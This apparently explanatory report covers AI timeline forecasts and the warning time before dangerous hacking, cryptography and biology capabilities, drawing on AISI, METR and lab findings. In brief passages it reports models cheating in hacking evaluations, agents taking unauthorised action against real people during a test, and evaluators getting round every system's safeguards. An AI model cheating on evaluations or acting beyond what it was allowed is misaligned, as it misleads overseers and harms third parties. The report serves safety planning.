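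*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a method that the group had come to trust more by August. The method extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put full automation around May 2028.

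*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also revised its forecast of AI progress beyond human level. It added the delay while developers retrain a model to benefit from new software, which made very fast progress less likely. Two other changes made fast progress more likely. Lifland raised the advantage of the best researchers from 3.7 to 4 times the median and assumed that AI's judgement improves slightly faster. An unpublished test had suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on research-judgement tasks with checkable answers.

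Less than three months later the group changed its forecast much more sharply, because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration from AI by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They admit that their model was wrong and have not worked out why.

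The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), other ways of estimating the tests' difficulty gave a pace from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. The public report also omits the evidence METR used to rule out faster growth in training compute.

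Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If that computing power had grown to twice its usual level, this alone could explain a 1.24-fold acceleration. He also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, which reached 12-fold in October. Even a 7-fold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, although OpenAI asked them to compare its newest AI with an older model, not with having no AI.

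Evidence from everyday work also points to slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI 2027's projections with data on the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario projected tasks more than 100 times as long as AI managed at an 80% success rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% but, barring a deliberate slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

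Tadepalli's most important objection is that faster AI research doesn't by itself provide data on surgery, management or other work where results are slow to arrive and hard to judge. The AI Futures Model treats AI that outperforms top experts at every task as one more milestone that better AI research will reach. METR studied only how fast AI research is speeding up, so even if its estimate is right, AI could become the best AI researcher and still take years to become the best at many other kinds of work.

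## How much warning should we expect before AI gains dangerous capabilities?

A single skill, such as breaking into computer networks, may be enough to make AI dangerous. How much warning we get depends on how far AI still has to go when someone first notices the danger, how fast it improves, and how long testing and reporting take. In hacking, at most a year passed between the first expert-level success in British government tests and an AI's takeover of a simulated company network. The public had less than four months' notice. In biology, AI outscored experts on written tests in 2024, but in mid-2025 it did not measurably help beginners complete a difficult series of laboratory tasks.

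### Calculating warning time

Warning time is the time between the first clear sign that a dangerous capability is approaching and its arrival, less the delays in testing and reporting:

warning time = (distance to the danger threshold / rate of progress) − delays

Suppose AI comes within 2 SDs of the level at which a skill becomes dangerous. If a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by 1 SD, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI will reach the dangerous level in 24 months. But developers who test every three months may not detect that AI is this close until three months later. If the results then take four months to reach the people who can act on them, those people will have 17 months left.

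Progress may be faster than this, since the figures given earlier for language models imply about 1.6 standard deviations a year. The first sign may also come late if the tests are poor. The table keeps the delays at seven months throughout.

| Case | Distance (SDs) | Progress (SDs a year) | Months to the threshold | Warning time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2 | 1 | 24 | 17 |
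| Faster progress | 2 | 1.6 | 15 | 8 |
| First sign comes half an SD late | 1.5 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| Faster progress and a late first sign | 1.5 | 1.6 | 11 | 4 |

Faster progress reduces warning time more than proportionally, because the delays stay the same. If progress were 60% faster, the 17 months of warning would shrink by more than half.

### Where the danger threshold lies

AI can become dangerous well before it matches the best human. If it helps novices do an expert's work, many more people could cause harm, even if it provides no information that experts lack. Suppose 1,000 specialists can do a dangerous job and one person in 10,000 would misuse the ability. Probably none of the specialists would. If AI lets a million people do the job, we should expect about 100 to misuse it.

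Other capabilities become dangerous only when AI surpasses the best humans, because experts have already built defences that the best human attackers can't get through. To break a cipher that has survived years of expert review, an AI has to find a weakness that all the reviewers missed.

In the basic example, each standard deviation (SD) corresponds to 12 months of AI progress. Lowering the threshold by one SD would reduce the warning time from 17 months to 5, and raising it by one SD would extend the warning time to 29 months. The warning time can therefore depend as much on where the threshold lies as on how fast AI improves.

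### What the explanations predict

Hacking has most of the features that accompanied fast progress elsewhere. A program can check immediately whether an attack worked, and practice networks called cyber ranges let an AI try repeatedly, as a simulator would. AI companies also spend heavily on improving AI's programming ability, a closely related skill. We should therefore expect AI to move through the expert level quickly and continue beyond it.

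In biology, AI should outscore experts on written tests long before it can make a beginner competent in a laboratory. Written tests have answer keys, so AI should improve at them quickly. It should improve more slowly at laboratory work, because experiments can take days or weeks and a failed one often doesn't show which step went wrong. Written tests are therefore an early but unreliable warning of dangerous capabilities.

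Some direct evidence for this distinction comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that models did much better at hacking, programming and mathematics when they could use more computing power per task. On a healthcare test, extra computing power soon stopped helping. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work.

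### Hacking

AISI grades its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and two years later at about 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years' experience, and no model could complete one before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

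Mythos Preview also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. A newer version of the model soon succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty, so the test doesn't show that AI could break into a well-defended network.

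If we take the first expert-level success as the first clear sign and this takeover as the threshold, AI took at most a year to get from one to the other. The British government could follow the results as they came in. The public lost most of that warning to reporting delays, because it learned of the expert-level success from AISI's December report, less than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

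Extrapolating the trend in AI hacking ability would have falsely reassured people. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research found a similar recent pace, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted.

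In mid-2025 the best models could complete tasks of a little over an hour about half the time. Going from one hour to 20 takes

log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings

At 8 months per doubling, AI would have needed about 35 months to complete the 20-hour attack, until mid-2028, or about 20 months at 4.7 months per doubling, until early 2027. A model completed it in less than a year. The comparison is rough, because a single simulated attack may be easier than other tasks of the same length. AISI also let models use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for the attack, but only 2.5 million for each of the tasks used to estimate the trend.

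When AISI raised that limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of tasks the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the February rate. Tests that stop a model too early can therefore underestimate its abilities by more than a year of progress. They also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from a higher limit. Over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

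AISI was also running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the smaller allowance, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. Other errors could exaggerate AI's progress. Experts only estimated how long most of the tasks would take a person, and AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

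### Finding flaws that experts had missed

In one case from cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secure, the threshold was above what expert reviewers had achieved. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

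For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody's data was at risk. Specialists had missed the weakness. The researcher who found it with AI's help was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave the model mostly organisational advice.

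A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break the most basic codes. If so, AI went from below beginner level to expert-level discoveries in about a year, faster than in any of the games or in programming contests. However, Anthropic gives no dated scores, and it published its strongest results. The reviewers may also have spent much less effort on HAWK than Mythos Preview did. Human experts sometimes find serious flaws late in such reviews too, as when they broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack is good evidence that AI can match top experts at this work, but one success can't show that it is reliably better than they are.

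Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and the public on 28 July. It could confirm the attack fairly easily by running it. Another Mythos Preview result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, was much harder to check. The model found it in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. As AI produces results faster, the time people need to check them may make up more of the delay before publication.

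### Biology

Models began to outperform people with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024. AISI reports that they passed experts at solving laboratory problems described in writing in mid-2024, and problems shown in photographs a year later. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties.

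By late 2026 such tests were too easy to give further warning. On a similar test about human pathogens, a score of 31% is better than the median expert's, and every model that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares scored between 48% and 61%.

AI also helps beginners with biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI often did better alone than with a novice's help. In a separate study, AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan.

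Practical laboratory work went very differently. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into a group with AI and a group with only the internet. They spent eight weeks on tasks that represent the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

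The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. AI probably helped a little in mid-2025, but much less than the written tests suggested.

How long the gap lasts depends partly on what held the novices back. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practising. Written advice may be a poor substitute for it, so this obstacle could last for years. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main problem, AI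 could become much more useful in the laboratory within a year or two, even if written advice remains a poor substitute for practice.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. Most people in the trial's internet-only group failed even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, which counts somewhat against this claim. But someone determined to cause harm might have more time or training.

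Trials like this are also slow. A team of four spent over a year preparing this one, and four new leading models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. METR suggests holding such trials about every six months. Even then, the six-month interval and the eight months from start to publication would use up 14 of the 24 months in the basic example, leaving 10.

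### Did experts foresee earlier advances?

Good forecasts could provide warning before any test does. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers on when AI would reach various milestones. The table gives the year by which they thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
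|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, but did not clearly pass the best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots that tidied homes still often made mistakes in 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | AI won Olympiad gold in 2025 and solved famous open problems in 2026 |
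| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | AI proved many such results in 2026, but people chose most of the problems |

The surveyed researchers were roughly right about when AI would master poker, but their forecast was too early for laundry and probably more than 20 years too late for the Putnam competition. Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when the question was about every occupation, the 50% point moved to 122 years.

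Forecasters were also too optimistic about physical work in the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasts predicted 16%.

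Experts have therefore expected progress too late in mathematics and too early in physical work. If hacking resembles mathematics, as its quick and exact feedback suggests, expert forecasts for it may also be too late. For biology, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters about later trials. Having seen the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A much higher rate in a new trial would be a clear sign that the danger was approaching faster than expected.

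### How developers set test intervals and safety margins

AI companies' safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities and the protections a company should have in place before its models acquire them. The early frameworks tied the timing of tests to growth in effective compute. Anthropic's, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further improvements to a trained model.

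How often this means in practice depends on the rate of growth:

| Increase in effective compute | Interval at tenfold growth a year | Interval at twentyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| Fourfold | 7.2 months | 5.6 months |
| Sixfold | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |

A framework also needs a safety margin, so that the alarm goes off before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a margin worth a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model is tested only after each fourfold increase, it could fall just short of the alarm level in one test and be only a 1.5-fold increase from danger by the next. At tenfold growth a year, that leaves about two months. Testing every three months would leave at least six months, so the time limit on testing adds more protection than the compute limit.

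A model can also become more capable between tests, through a new version or better supporting software. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the earlier version had failed. AISI reports that one model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points when AISI improved the instructions and tools it gave the model. So even a careful test before release can underestimate what people will later do with the same model.

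Developers also need time to act on a warning. METR estimates that recent safeguards against biological and chemical misuse took months to build, and recommends that companies develop them before a trial shows they are needed. A company can tighten the safeguards later on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on an open-weight model, because it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded to run themselves.

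### Unreleased models and real-world obstacles

Outsiders can test only the models that companies give them. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of these, the public gets six months less warning. The lost warning matters less for misuse, because attackers can't use the unreleased model unless they steal it.

Keeping a model private offers less protection if the model itself behaves dangerously, because it can cause harm during testing, before the tests have given any warning. In 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation.

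Safeguards can delay misuse after a company releases a model. AISI reports that it got around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the expert work required rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Open-weight models limit how long this protection lasts, because users can easily remove their safeguards. Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to find and repair weaknesses, but that time is getting shorter. According to AISI, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

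Real-world obstacles also add time. Companies monitor their networks, and most people can't complete difficult laboratory work even with expert advice. Good network defences may delay AI hackers only briefly, because AI developers can add defenders to a practice network and train a model against them. The laboratory obstacle is likely to last longer because laboratory practice is harder to speed up, though better advice could remove part of the difficulty.

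The evidence that warning will be short is stronger for hacking than for biology. Testers have already underestimated models' hacking ability by the equivalent of a year's progress, and AI has improved faster than two successive trends implied. Governments should therefore plan for months of warning rather than years. Warning could be considerably longer for biology, but the best evidence for that is a single trial of models that are now more than a year old.
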